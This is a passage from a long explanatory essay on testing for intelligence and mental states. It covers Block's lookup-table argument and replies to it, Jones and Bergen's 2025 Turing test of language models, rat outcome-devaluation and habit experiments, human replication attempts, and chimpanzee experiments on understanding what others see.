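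| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, in case he is wrong by a thousand zeros | About 4,000 characters | 4 minutes |

This limit is a physical version of the one on the turnstile's number of states, which allowed three short tests to prove that the turnstile worked correctly. It is much easier to justify than a limit for one particular machine, because no machine can be larger than the universe.

The assumption about random conversations is harder to accept. Real judges say hello and ask where the other person lives, so they keep returning to a small part of the range. A program with good stored replies for that part could do well without any general capacity. Shieber recognises a deliberate version of this problem, which he calls the "cooked demo". If a judge keeps to subjects he knows a program can handle, the transcript will look impressive but prove nothing. Only the judge knows whether he chose his questions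 this way, so other people should not accept the transcript as proof just because it convinced him.

The limit on storage also does not rule out a machine that gets its replies from elsewhere. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges correctly conclude that they are talking to an intelligent person, because they are talking to each other. The program stores almost nothing, and the tester can catch it only by cutting off its outside contact.

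Shieber claims to have answered Block's argument, but he does not claim to have shown that whatever passes the test is intelligent. His calculation shows that an isolated machine that passes a properly random test is not a table of conversations. It must use the same parts to produce many different replies, so it must exploit regularities in language or in the world. These regularities can be shallow. ELIZA, for example, relied on the fact that people who mention their fathers are usually willing to say more about them.

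### McDermott on where the table would come from

McDermott doubts even the widely accepted claim that Block's table would be unintelligent, and asks how anyone could produce it. If an actor sat behind the screen and typed Aunt Bertha's replies, he would be cheating. McDermott thinks it would still be cheating if 10³⁶⁷ actors each prepared a reply to one possible message before the judge typed anything, and the machine then sent the right one. He thinks the same if the actors prepare two turns ahead, or three, or all fifty. He concludes that a table written by people is only a delayed way of talking to them, and should not be allowed in the test.

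His alternative begins with a program that works as Aunt Bertha's mind does, on the assumption that such a program is possible. It has a store of beliefs. It reads a message, works out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next message. Software engineers often rewrite programs to make them faster without changing their output, and McDermott describes a series of rewritings that would turn this one into Block's table:

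1. Replace the general instruction to work out a reply with a separate instruction for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible messages.
2. Under each instruction the message is now fixed, so calculate the reply and the new beliefs in advance, and keep only the reply as something to print.
3. Do the same for every message that could come next, and continue until the hour is full.

When this is finished, the beliefs are gone and only a table of conversations and replies remains. McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no such point and concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program must also attribute them to the table.

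The lack of a sharp boundary is a poor reason for this conclusion. There is no exact second at which day becomes night, but noon and midnight are still different. The rewriting also requires a computer to run the Aunt Bertha program through every possible conversation to calculate the table's replies in advance. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, but if the original program has mental states, presumably all these runs of it do too. In that case the table records what they produced, just as the other table recorded the work of the actors, and McDermott's own rule would exclude it.

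His warning against inferring too much from the tree is more convincing. Any computer that runs for only an hour and never returns to an earlier state has a tree of possible histories, even one running a detailed model of a mind. Recording a place in a tree with 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ endings takes about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, which an ordinary laptop could easily store. The machines differ in whether they move through the tree by a compact set of rules or by an unimaginably long list, but the tree is the same in both cases.

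### Language models in the Turing test

For decades the programs that people entered in Turing tests were simple, closer to ELIZA than to a model of a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one that fooled half its judges in 1991 and another that fooled a third in 2014, but these were small trials that gave little idea of how an average interrogator would do.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a larger experiment in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges were university students and people recruited online. Each judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. A judge who could not tell them apart would choose the program as the person half the time.

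| Program | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

Judges were therefore right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, well below the 70% in Turing's prediction. By Shieber's calculation, neither of the successful models can have been a complete table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover only the first 43 characters of a conversation, or about nine words.

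The results do not show what the models were doing instead. A model could combine remembered phrases with some general rules, and five minutes of a judge's improvised questions would not reveal how much it relied on each. The results also do not show how far the models' abilities extended beyond the subjects that came up.

The scores are also a poor measure of competence. GPT-4o could write computer programs and explain physics, but it did no better than a keyword program from the 1960s. Without instructions to play a rather introverted young person who uses slang, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were taken for the person less than half the time, yet those instructions contained no information about most of the subjects a judge might raise. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would win only 50% of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so judges must have found some of its features more human than those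 of the actual people. Its casual style may have been one of them.

A judge testing for competence would ask difficult questions on many unrelated subjects. But a machine that answered them all correctly would lose the imitation game, because no ordinary person could do that. Turing noted the reverse problem, that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

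## Rats pressing a lever after the reward has lost its value

Psychologists developed the outcome devaluation test to find out why a trained rat presses a lever. They change what the animal wants but not its surroundings, unlike Pfungst, who changed what a horse could see, and Fabre, who moved a wasp's cricket.

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists followed Edward Thorndike, who held that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made. In their view, the lever comes to trigger pressing, and the rat does not need to know that pressing produces food. Others, such as Edward Tolman, thought that the rat presses because it expects a pellet. Both theories predict that a hungry rat will keep pressing, so watching it press cannot show which theory is right.

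Psychologists now call a response a habit if a stimulus triggers it regardless of its consequences, and a goal-directed action if it depends on knowing what the response produces and wanting that result. People do both. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, cites a man who meant to get his car out but stopped in the back porch on his way to the garage and put on his boots and gardening jacket.

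### How the test works

The rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. Then, without letting it press the lever, the experimenter gives it free pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. A milder method is to let the rat eat the pellets until it wants no more. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

When the pellets are paired with nausea, the rat gets them without pressing the lever, because nausea that followed pressing might punish it directly and weaken even a pure habit. The experimenter withholds food in the final test for the same reason. A rat that received nauseating pellets whenever it pressed could learn during the test to stop, which would not show that it already knew what pressing produced.

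If pressing is a habit, the rat should press as often as one that still likes the pellets, because nothing has weakened the connection between the lever and the response. If pressing is goal-directed, the rat should press less. To do so, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant.

After the main test, the experimenter usually makes the lever deliver pellets again. If the rats that had been ill now press less than the others, they dislike the pellets. Without this check, a rat that kept pressing in the main test might just have still wanted the food.

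### Adams and Dickinson's control group

In Christopher Adams's first attempt, in 1980, the rats seemed to press the lever out of habit. After five days of training, they were tested with the lever producing no pellets, and rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed as often as rats that had not. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had learned to dislike them pressed less, so the aversion was real.

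In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) obtained the opposite result. According to Nelson, their rats earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. The rats also received a second kind of food for free, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation with the earned food in the other. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats dislike the earned food and the control group dislike the free food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less.

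Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a familiar food, and later checks showed that their aversions were about equally strong. Feeling generally unwell or losing their appetite therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups. That difference depended on whether the food they had come to dislike was the one that pressing the lever had produced.

Even with this control, the sight of the lever might have reminded the rats of the food that usually arrived when they were near it, and put them off approaching. They could then have pressed less without knowing that pressing caused the food. To rule this out, an experimenter could use a single lever that a rat pushes left for one food and right for another, so that the sight of the lever is equally associated with both foods.

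### What long training does

In 1982 Adams varied the amount and type of training in three experiments. Half the rats in each group learned to dislike the pellets. The numbers of presses in this table are approximate where rats had to press an average of nine or ten times for a pellet.

| Training | Presses | Pellets | Did rats that disliked the pellets press less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | Yes |
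| Long, every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | No |
| Some presses rewarded, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Some presses rewarded, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Short, some presses rewarded | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Long, some presses rewarded | 4,550 | 500 | No |
| Short, with free pellets and no lever for nine sessions | 550 | 100 earned, several hundred free | No |

In the first experiment, once pellets were available again, all the rats that had been ill pressed the lever less, including those with long training. The long-trained rats had therefore been pressing for pellets they did not want. The same movement in the same box was flexible after 100 rewarded presses and rigid after 500.

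The results in the table suggest that repetition alone does not turn an action into a habit. Rats that pressed 500 times for 100 pellets remained flexible if they did it in two days. The rats in the last row became rigid after no more pressing than the flexible rats two rows above them, so extra exposure to the food must have mattered too.

Dickinson suggested in 1985 that the important factor is whether the animal still experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, a rat presses at varying rates and gets more food when it presses more. After long training, it presses steadily, so it no longer finds out what happens when it presses less.

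The way an experimenter schedules rewards can also hide this correlation. If a pellet requires ten presses on average, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat gets roughly one pellet a minute whether it presses 20 times or 40. Dickinson and two colleagues compared these schedules in 1983, using extra groups to control for the chance that a press would be rewarded and the time between rewards. Only the rats rewarded for a number of presses pressed less after devaluation.

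Nelson's experiments also support Dickinson. Rats formed habits as they settled into steady rates of pressing. When Nelson disrupted that routine by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, even long-trained rats became sensitive to the value of the food, so the rigidity is not necessarily permanent.

Extensive practice does not always make a response rigid. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same food, one practised moderately and the other extensively, and a third response for a different food. Devaluing the shared food reduced both of its responses equally. Dickinson and colleagues replied that having several responses and rewards keeps an animal aware of what each response produces. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation as a group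 after at least 100 sessions. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box to signal each trial, and rats lost their sensitivity within six sessions. The amount of training therefore predicts rigidity poorly unless one also knows what the rat experienced during it.

An animal can be rigid in one behaviour and flexible in another at the same time. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats given amphetamine before training, which makes habits form sooner. After the pellets were devalued, the rats pressed the lever as often as before but went less often to the tray where the pellets used to arrive. Whether they seemed rigid or flexible therefore depended on which behaviour was recorded.

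### Separating the two kinds of control in the brain

Researchers have also damaged small areas of rats' brains to see whether habits and goal-directed actions depend on different mechanisms. Henry Yin and colleagues studied the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, in rats trained for long enough that pressing would normally become habitual. Rats with damage to the outer part of this structure pressed less after devaluation, but undamaged rats and those with damage to the inner part kept pressing. Yin and colleagues later found that damage towards the back of the inner part made pressing habitual.

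Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found a similar division in the prefrontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex were insensitive to devaluation even after short training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex remained sensitive even after long training.

These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens or weakens a single mechanism, because damage to one brain area removed the flexibility that rats normally have early in training, while damage to another removed the rigidity that normally develops later.

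Coutureau and Killcross then trained rats until they became rigid, and temporarily switched off their infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They evidently still knew what pressing produced, but something had prevented them from using that knowledge, so their performance had not shown their competence. The devaluation test alone could not have established this, because rats press in the same way whether they have lost the knowledge or are not using it.

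### Attempts to produce the effect in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported, from a study of only 31 volunteers, that long training also makes people insensitive to devaluation. The volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of them until they no longer wanted it, and could then press again. Those who had trained for three days adjusted their pressing less than those who had trained for one.

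de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce a similar effect, twice by closely following Tricomi's procedure. They devalued the outcome by disconnecting an electrode, removing an earpiece, announcing that some coins would now cost points, or letting people eat their fill.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
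|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses in one day | About 8,600 presses in three days |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses in one day | About 11,400 presses in three days |

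In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected side and by 2% for the other side. The noise experiment came closest to showing a training effect, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In each of the two snack experiments, the results were nearly four times as probable if training made no difference as if it did.

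De Wit and colleagues consider several explanations. Their volunteers may have needed more practice to form habits. They may also have formed habits but deliberately overridden them, which would be easy in a quiet laboratory without distractions. The instructions could have helped too, since they reminded people each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack.

Another, more general weakness of the test is that a person may keep responding because of either strong habits or weak goal-directed control. In one study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, errors were related to how well the patients knew what each response produced, not to how well they knew which response went with each picture. This suggests weak control rather than strong habits, although researchers had often taken such patients' poor scores as a sign of excessive habit.

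Two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's training effect. But most of their volunteers barely adjusted to devaluation even after only one day of training. Both groups concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further practice adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these volunteers still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it at once, so they could have been pressing to save some for later. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would reduce the volunteer's payment. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Longer training did not make people more rigid and may have helped them adjust. Of those who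 trained for three days, 77% clearly adjusted, compared with 56% of those who trained for one.

The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued picture higher for pleasantness. In the data from Pool's and Gera's groups, people also adjusted less when their liking for the devalued snack had fallen less. So some apparent habits were probably sensible attempts to get something the person still wanted. But these correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so they do not show that every apparent habit had this cause.

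Some newer methods have found an effect of training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with extra practice on one set were biased towards it when they answered in about half a second to a second, but the bias had almost gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. The same person may therefore be rigid or flexible depending on how long they have to respond.

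### Heyes and Dickinson on belief and desire

Dennett would take the intentional stance towards a chess computer if that helped to predict its moves. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard for animals. They held that an intentional explanation of an action is justified only if experiments show that the action results rationally from a belief that it causes access to some outcome and a desire for that outcome.

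An experimenter tests for the desire by changing the value of the outcome, as in the devaluation test, and for the belief by changing whether the action still causes the outcome. Dickinson and three colleagues tested for the belief in 1998 with rats that had learned to press two levers for pellets. The experimenters began to deliver sugar solution at random intervals, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both. By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, a rat's pressing can be intentional early in training and stop being intentional later.

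The biologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Colin Allen objected that nobody can test a claim about a single belief or desire in isolation, because one can always explain a failed prediction by revising some other assumption about what the animal wants or knows. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept this and give an example from Dickinson's research. Rats that learned to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry change their pressing when they become thirsty only if they have previously consumed the foods used in the experiment while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this and saw no change would wrongly conclude that the pressing was not intentional. Heyes and Dickinson reply that their criteria are practical guides, not meant to settle the matter with one experiment. Scientists still need to be able to say when an intentional explanation has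 failed, or people will apply it even to sunflowers turning towards the light.

Allen and Bekoff also defended animals that appear to fail the test of belief. In one experiment, chicks kept running towards a food bowl even though approaching it usually made them lose the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks succeeded about 30% of the time, which might have been enough for them to keep believing that approaching worked.

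Heyes and Dickinson answer with the case of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal to get food. When they arranged for pecking to cancel the food, the bird eventually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It completed two such cycles in 40 trials. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking produced food, the bird should not have resumed after a period in which it got food only when it did not peck. This is a good reply about the pigeon, but it does not show that the chicks behaved for the same reason.

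Another objection was that the criteria neglect evolution and life in the wild, and that a belief or desire might cause behaviour with no rational connection to its content. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then distinguish such behaviour from behaviour not caused by a belief. They add that evolution makes even unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings. An experimenter therefore has to create situations in which the usual response no longer works, as Fabre did when he moved the cricket.

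Their argument is convincing as a rule about evidence, though an animal could still have beliefs that no available experiment reveals. Passing a test is also evidence only about the particular change the animal faced. Dickinson's thirst experiments show how narrow an ability can be, because rats can take account of nausea caused by a food and yet not anticipate how its value will change with thirst. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley calls such limited abilities "islands of practical rationality". Hurley thinks an animal can have its own reasons for acting in one context without being able to apply them in others.

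Tests that seem to measure the same ability may also disagree in people. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared outcome devaluation with a test in which people had to learn new responses to familiar signals, and got different results from the two. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a version of the degraded contingency test in which responding prevented the reward. This test, too, failed to show people forming habits through long training.

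### Sterrett's proposal

In *Too many instincts*, the philosopher Susan Sterrett proposes a sign of intelligence that would apply to animals, people and machines. A system shows this sign when, in an unfamiliar situation, it overrides a habitual response that would be inappropriate and does something more appropriate. Sterrett argues that Descartes, Hume, Darwin and William James would all have accepted this sign, although they disagreed about which creatures are intelligent and how reason is related to instinct.

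The idea came from an unusual reading of Turing in Sterrett's *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence* (1999). Turing first described a party game in which a man tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test compares how often each succeeds. The man has to notice when the answers that come naturally to him would give him away, and think of better ones. Sterrett considers this a better test than the usual one because it relies on resourcefulness and "a critical attitude to one's habitual responses", and the machine can do well without behaving like the man.

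The proposal is more demanding than the devaluation test. Adams's briefly trained rats pressed less for spoiled food, but they may not have had a habit to override. The long-trained rats had one and failed to override it. The people in de Wit's snack experiments pressed less for the devalued snack, even after thousands of presses in training, though they did not stop altogether. This counts as overriding only if they had formed a habit, which the experiments failed to establish. The people who were biased after half a second and nearly unbiased after three seconds come closer to meeting the proposal, since the bias shows there was something to override. However, they had already learned the response they switched to, so the situation was not really unfamiliar.

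To apply the proposal, a tester must therefore know the system's history as well as its behaviour in the test. The tester has to establish that the system has a habit, that the habit would be unsuitable in the new situation, and that nobody has prepared the system for that situation. An experimenter can check these conditions for a rat raised in a laboratory, because the experimenter controls its training. It is much harder to know what an animal that grew up elsewhere has already learned.

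## Apes and what others can see: one understanding or many rules

An adult chimpanzee comes to an experiment with years of unrecorded social experience, including many disputes over food. A subordinate that reaches for fruit in front of a dominant animal usually loses it, so it has good reason to care about what the dominant can see. Jane Goodall reported that one chimpanzee spotted fruit in a tree but avoided looking at it until the others had left. It may have understood that they would see where it was looking, or it may have learned not to look at food in company because it had lost food that way before.

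Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or wanting, to others "mindreading". An ape that understood seeing could apply this one idea in many situations, including new ones. An ape with a separate rule for each familiar situation might do equally well until it met a situation its rules did not cover.

### Competing for food

Early experiments suggested that chimpanzees understand little about seeing. They begged from a person facing them rather than from one whose back was turned. But when only one of two people had a bucket over his head, they begged from either. Some researchers thought this test was unnatural, because chimpanzees rarely get food from a helpful partner and usually have to compete for it.

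Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made chimpanzees compete for food. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) A subordinate and a dominant waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room. They could see each other and two pieces of food in the middle room under their partly raised doors. In the most important test, one piece lay in the open and the other lay behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, a critical replication, give the sample as nine subordinates in 27 pairs.

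The subordinates took more of the hidden food. The experimenters had given them a small head start, so they had to choose before they could see where the dominant was going. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, adds that the preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, even though these chimpanzees had never competed around a transparent barrier.

In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) then varied what the dominant had seen earlier. They put the food behind one of two barriers, always on the subordinate's side.

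| What the experimenters did | What the subordinates did |
|---|---|
| Hid the food while the dominant's door was closed | Took more food than when the dominant had watched |
| Moved the food after the dominant had seen it hidden | Took more food than when the dominant had watched the move |
| Replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not | Took more food than when the same dominant stayed |
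| Hid two pieces, only one of them in the dominant's view | Did not choose consistently between them |

In the first two comparisons, nine subordinates competed in 33 pairs, with four trials per pair in each condition. Eight of the subordinates took more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed, and one showed no difference. Their success did not change reliably over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn what to do during the experiment. The dominant could not see the food at the moment of choice in any condition, so a rule about what a rival can see now would not have been enough to produce the difference.

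Hare and colleagues attribute the failure with two hidden pieces to a change in the nature of the competition, not to a lack of understanding. They may be right, but von Osten also had an explanation for his horse's failures, so theirs needs to be tested separately.

The head start turned out to be essential for telling an understanding of sight from a simple response to a rival's movements. Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, ran a similar competition with eleven capuchins, a South American monkey. When both animals entered together, subordinates got 76% of the hidden pieces and only 3% of the visible ones. But when subordinates had a head start, they no longer went for the hidden food first. Apparently they had been watching where the dominant went and taking what was left.

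Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli suspected that something similar was true of chimpanzees. They tested seven adults and recorded which piece of food each subordinate reached for first and which it ended up with. The subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but they did not reach for the hidden food first. The dominant usually took the visible piece and left the hidden one. In later experiments, even the chimpanzees that tended to approach the hidden food did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from those that did not.

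This criticism affects only one of the two measures in the original study, because Hare and colleagues also recorded which piece each subordinate approached first. However, two experimenters decided this by agreement after each trial, without video. The replication also had a weakness, because its two pieces of food were closer together than in the original study. An early draft of the original paper had given the wrong distance. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007) again found the preference for hidden food and suggested that spacing might explain the disagreement, since it affects how intensely the chimpanzees compete. In some arrangements, a chimpanzee can do well with a strategy that ignores what the rival sees.

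### The logical problem

Even if every replication had succeeded, a more general objection would remain. An ape that understands seeing cannot observe it directly, so it has to infer what another animal sees from things such as open eyes, a head turned towards the food and the absence of a barrier, and then use that conclusion to decide what to do. Another ape could go straight from the same observations to the same action by following a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant has an open line of gaze to it". Povinelli and his colleagues pointed out that the two apes would behave identically. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

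More experiments of the same kind do not settle whether apes understand seeing or follow many rules. To test whether an ape responds to what a rival sees, an experimenter must let the rival see the food in one condition and not in another, and the ape must be able to tell which condition it is in. But whatever enables the ape to tell is an observable cue, so it could also be part of a rule. An ape that understands seeing needs the same cues as one that follows rules, so removing them would not distinguish the two. With the horse Hans, Pfungst could hide the questioner's head without making the sum any harder, because a horse that could really add would not have needed that cue.

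The experiments still rule out particular rules. A chimpanzee that preferred food beside a barrier would not have lost the preference when the barrier was transparent. One that relied on the order in which doors opened and closed would not have acted differently when a new dominant replaced the old one. But a sceptic can always add another rule or widen an old one, as Kripke's sceptic about addition can. For example, the rule could become "leave food alone if this particular dominant was facing it when it was last moved".

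An ape could work out what others can see by using many narrow rules about barriers, doors and turned backs, or a single broad rule about lines of gaze. The broad rule would also work with barriers the ape had never met. Call's explanation is closer to the broad rule. He thinks chimpanzees have general knowledge about seeing and can use it to solve new problems, but he doesn't think this requires any insight into what seeing is like for someone else.

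He illustrates the difference with a young chimpanzee whose mother refused to let him nurse. The youngster screamed and gestured as though an adolescent male were attacking him. The youngster may have done so only because screaming in such situations had got him milk before. He may have worked out that his mother would come to protect him and that he could then nurse. Or he may have intended her to believe, falsely, that someone was attacking him. The first explanation involves only a narrow habit. The other two involve a flexible ability, but only the last involves mindreading.

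### Thirty links or eleven

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a way to recognise a single understanding from the pattern of an animal's behaviour. He suggested that many cues might produce one state inside the animal, which controls many responses. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable.

Thirst is a familiar example. A rat may have gone without water, eaten dry food or received an injection of salt. In each case it will drink more, press a lever faster for water and tolerate a more bitter taste in it. Nine connections could explain this, one from each cause to each effect. It is simpler to suppose that each cause makes the rat thirsty and that thirst has the three effects, which takes only six connections.

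If there are n cues and m responses, separate rules require n × m links, while an intermediate state requires n + m. If an ape recognises six signs that a rival cannot see something and has five ways of using this information, separate rules would need 6 × 5 = 30 links, and an intermediate state would need 6 + 5 = 11. Call reports that Whiten considered the model with fewer links more economical.

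The saving depends on having several responses as well as several cues. It equals

nm − (n + m) = (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1,

which is 19 in this example. If there is only one response, the saving is −1, so the intermediate state actually costs one link more. This matters for the food competition experiments, because they varied the cues in many ways but measured much the same response each time, which was going for the food. However many barriers and doors the experimenters had added, the economy argument would have given no reason to prefer an intermediate state.

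Hare and colleagues (2006) had eight chimpanzees compete with a person for food. The chimpanzees approached the food by a route hidden from the person's view, even when this meant a detour. Call describes young chimpanzees that used visual gestures mainly when the other animal was looking at them, but touched others regardless of where they were looking. Chimpanzees also walk round a barrier to find out what someone on the other side is looking at. If one state controls all these responses, explaining them takes considerably fewer rules than if each response has its own.

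But it is doubtful whether fewer links make an explanation more likely to be true, since evolution and learning need not produce the simplest mechanism. An animal that has had thousands of encounters over food could easily have learned thirty rules, and its brain might have room for thousands more. Counting links also leaves out how complex the mechanism behind them is. A direct link from a turned back to taking food may be easy to learn, whereas a state that combines information about barriers, doors and past events may require much more machinery.

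In *Do chimpanzees know what others see – or only where they look?*, Tomasello and Call (2006) give a better reason to doubt the list of rules. They point out that there is rarely evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn each rule. For example, a sceptic who proposes a rule about transparent barriers should be able to explain how a chimpanzee that had never competed around such a barrier could have learned it.

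The two models also make different predictions. Suppose the ape learns a seventh sign indicating that a rival cannot see. If the ape has an intermediate state, it needs only one new link and all five responses should follow at once, whereas if it has separate rules, it needs five new links and should have to learn each response separately. An experimenter could run a transfer test by teaching the new sign with one response and then testing the others. The result would be evidence whether or not nature prefers economical designs. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, a study published in 2016, suggests that Whiten's idea may be the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept.

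However, neither the link count nor this transfer test would show what the intermediate state represents. A state representing "the rival has no open line of gaze to the food" would have the same six incoming and five outgoing links as one representing "the rival cannot see the food".

### Bennett's criterion

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *Cognitive ethology* (1983) that an explanation by beliefs and desires is justified if it covers a group of actions that no single mechanical generalisation covers, even though each movement may also have a mechanical explanation. If one mechanical generalisation covers the whole group, the mechanical explanation is better because it is more basic.

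An animal might seem to escape from leopards whenever it has evidence that one is near, but turn out to make the same movement every time, and only when it detects a particular chemical. The rule "When it smells this chemical, it moves these muscles" would then cover every case without assuming that the animal knows anything about leopards. To find out whether it knows more, a researcher must give it other evidence of leopards, such as a sound, and put it in situations where it needs other ways of escaping. If it still does something suitable, either immediately or after a fair chance to learn, its actions may have nothing in common except that they are ways of avoiding leopards.

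Bennett later called this the unity condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993), he contrasts a sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical with an animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many signs. If we know that the second animal wants food, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even without knowing which movements it will make. Bennett uses the condition to explain why people resist Dennett's claim that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. A thermostat does one thing in response to one kind of change, so attributing "beliefs" and "desires" to it doesn't bring different behaviours under a single explanation.

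The chimpanzees' behaviour partly meets Bennett's condition. An opaque barrier, a door that was closed when the food was hidden and the arrival of a new rival have little in common physically, but in each case the rival does not see the food or did not see where it went. The chimpanzees' responses also vary, from taking a piece of food to making a detour. But a sceptic can describe all these cues in terms of the rival's past and present lines of gaze. It is unclear whether this counts as mechanical in Bennett's sense, because an unbroken line between a rival's eyes and a piece of food is not a simple stimulus like a smell. To detect it, an animal must recognise eyes, work out where they are pointing and judge what would block their view.

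Bennett also recognises that no animal does everything that would get it what it wants. He could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, but it would not do so unless he somehow told it about this rule. A fair test must therefore allow for what information the animal has, which makes failures hard to interpret. The chimpanzees that begged from a person with a bucket over his head may not have understood seeing, or may not have known that a bucket blocks a person's sight.

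His condition justifies a way of explaining behaviour but does not reveal the mechanism that produces it. Block's table of conversations would easily meet the condition, since its replies have nothing in common except that they make sense. Whiten's proposal is bolder because it is about how the animal works inside.

### The goggles test

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes, who had worked with Dickinson on how to test for beliefs and desires in rats, proposed an experiment to separate what an ape can observe about others from what those others can see. The ape would first try on two pairs of goggles that looked the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It could see through only one pair. It would then meet people wearing the goggles. Because it had never watched anyone wear them, it could not have learned how people with each colour behave, and could tell who was able to see only by drawing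 on its own experience. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined the design.

A version of this test works with human infants. Karg and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, describe a study in which some infants tried an opaque blindfold and others tried a trick one that was see-through up close. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. Infants who had tried the opaque one were less likely than the others to follow the adult's gaze.

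Karg and colleagues gave chimpanzees experience of two objects, one see-through and one opaque. In the test, both objects looked opaque from where the chimpanzee was, but the experimenter could see through one of them. The chimpanzees used what they had learned when they were competing with the experimenter, but not when the task was to follow the experimenter's gaze. This is a problem for the idea of a single intermediate state, which should have influenced both responses. Perhaps the chimpanzees cared less about where a person was looking when there was nothing to win, but the result by itself is equally compatible with an ability that works only in competition.

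Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a test of whether apes expect someone to act on a mistaken belief. One group of apes discovered that a new barrier was see-through at close range, and the other group discovered that it was opaque. The two versions looked the same from a distance.

All the apes then watched a video while a camera tracked their eyes. It showed the following events:

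1. An actor saw an object hidden under one of two identical boxes.
2. The actor went behind the new barrier.
3. While he was there, the object moved to a different place and then left the scene altogether.
4. The actor came back to look for it.

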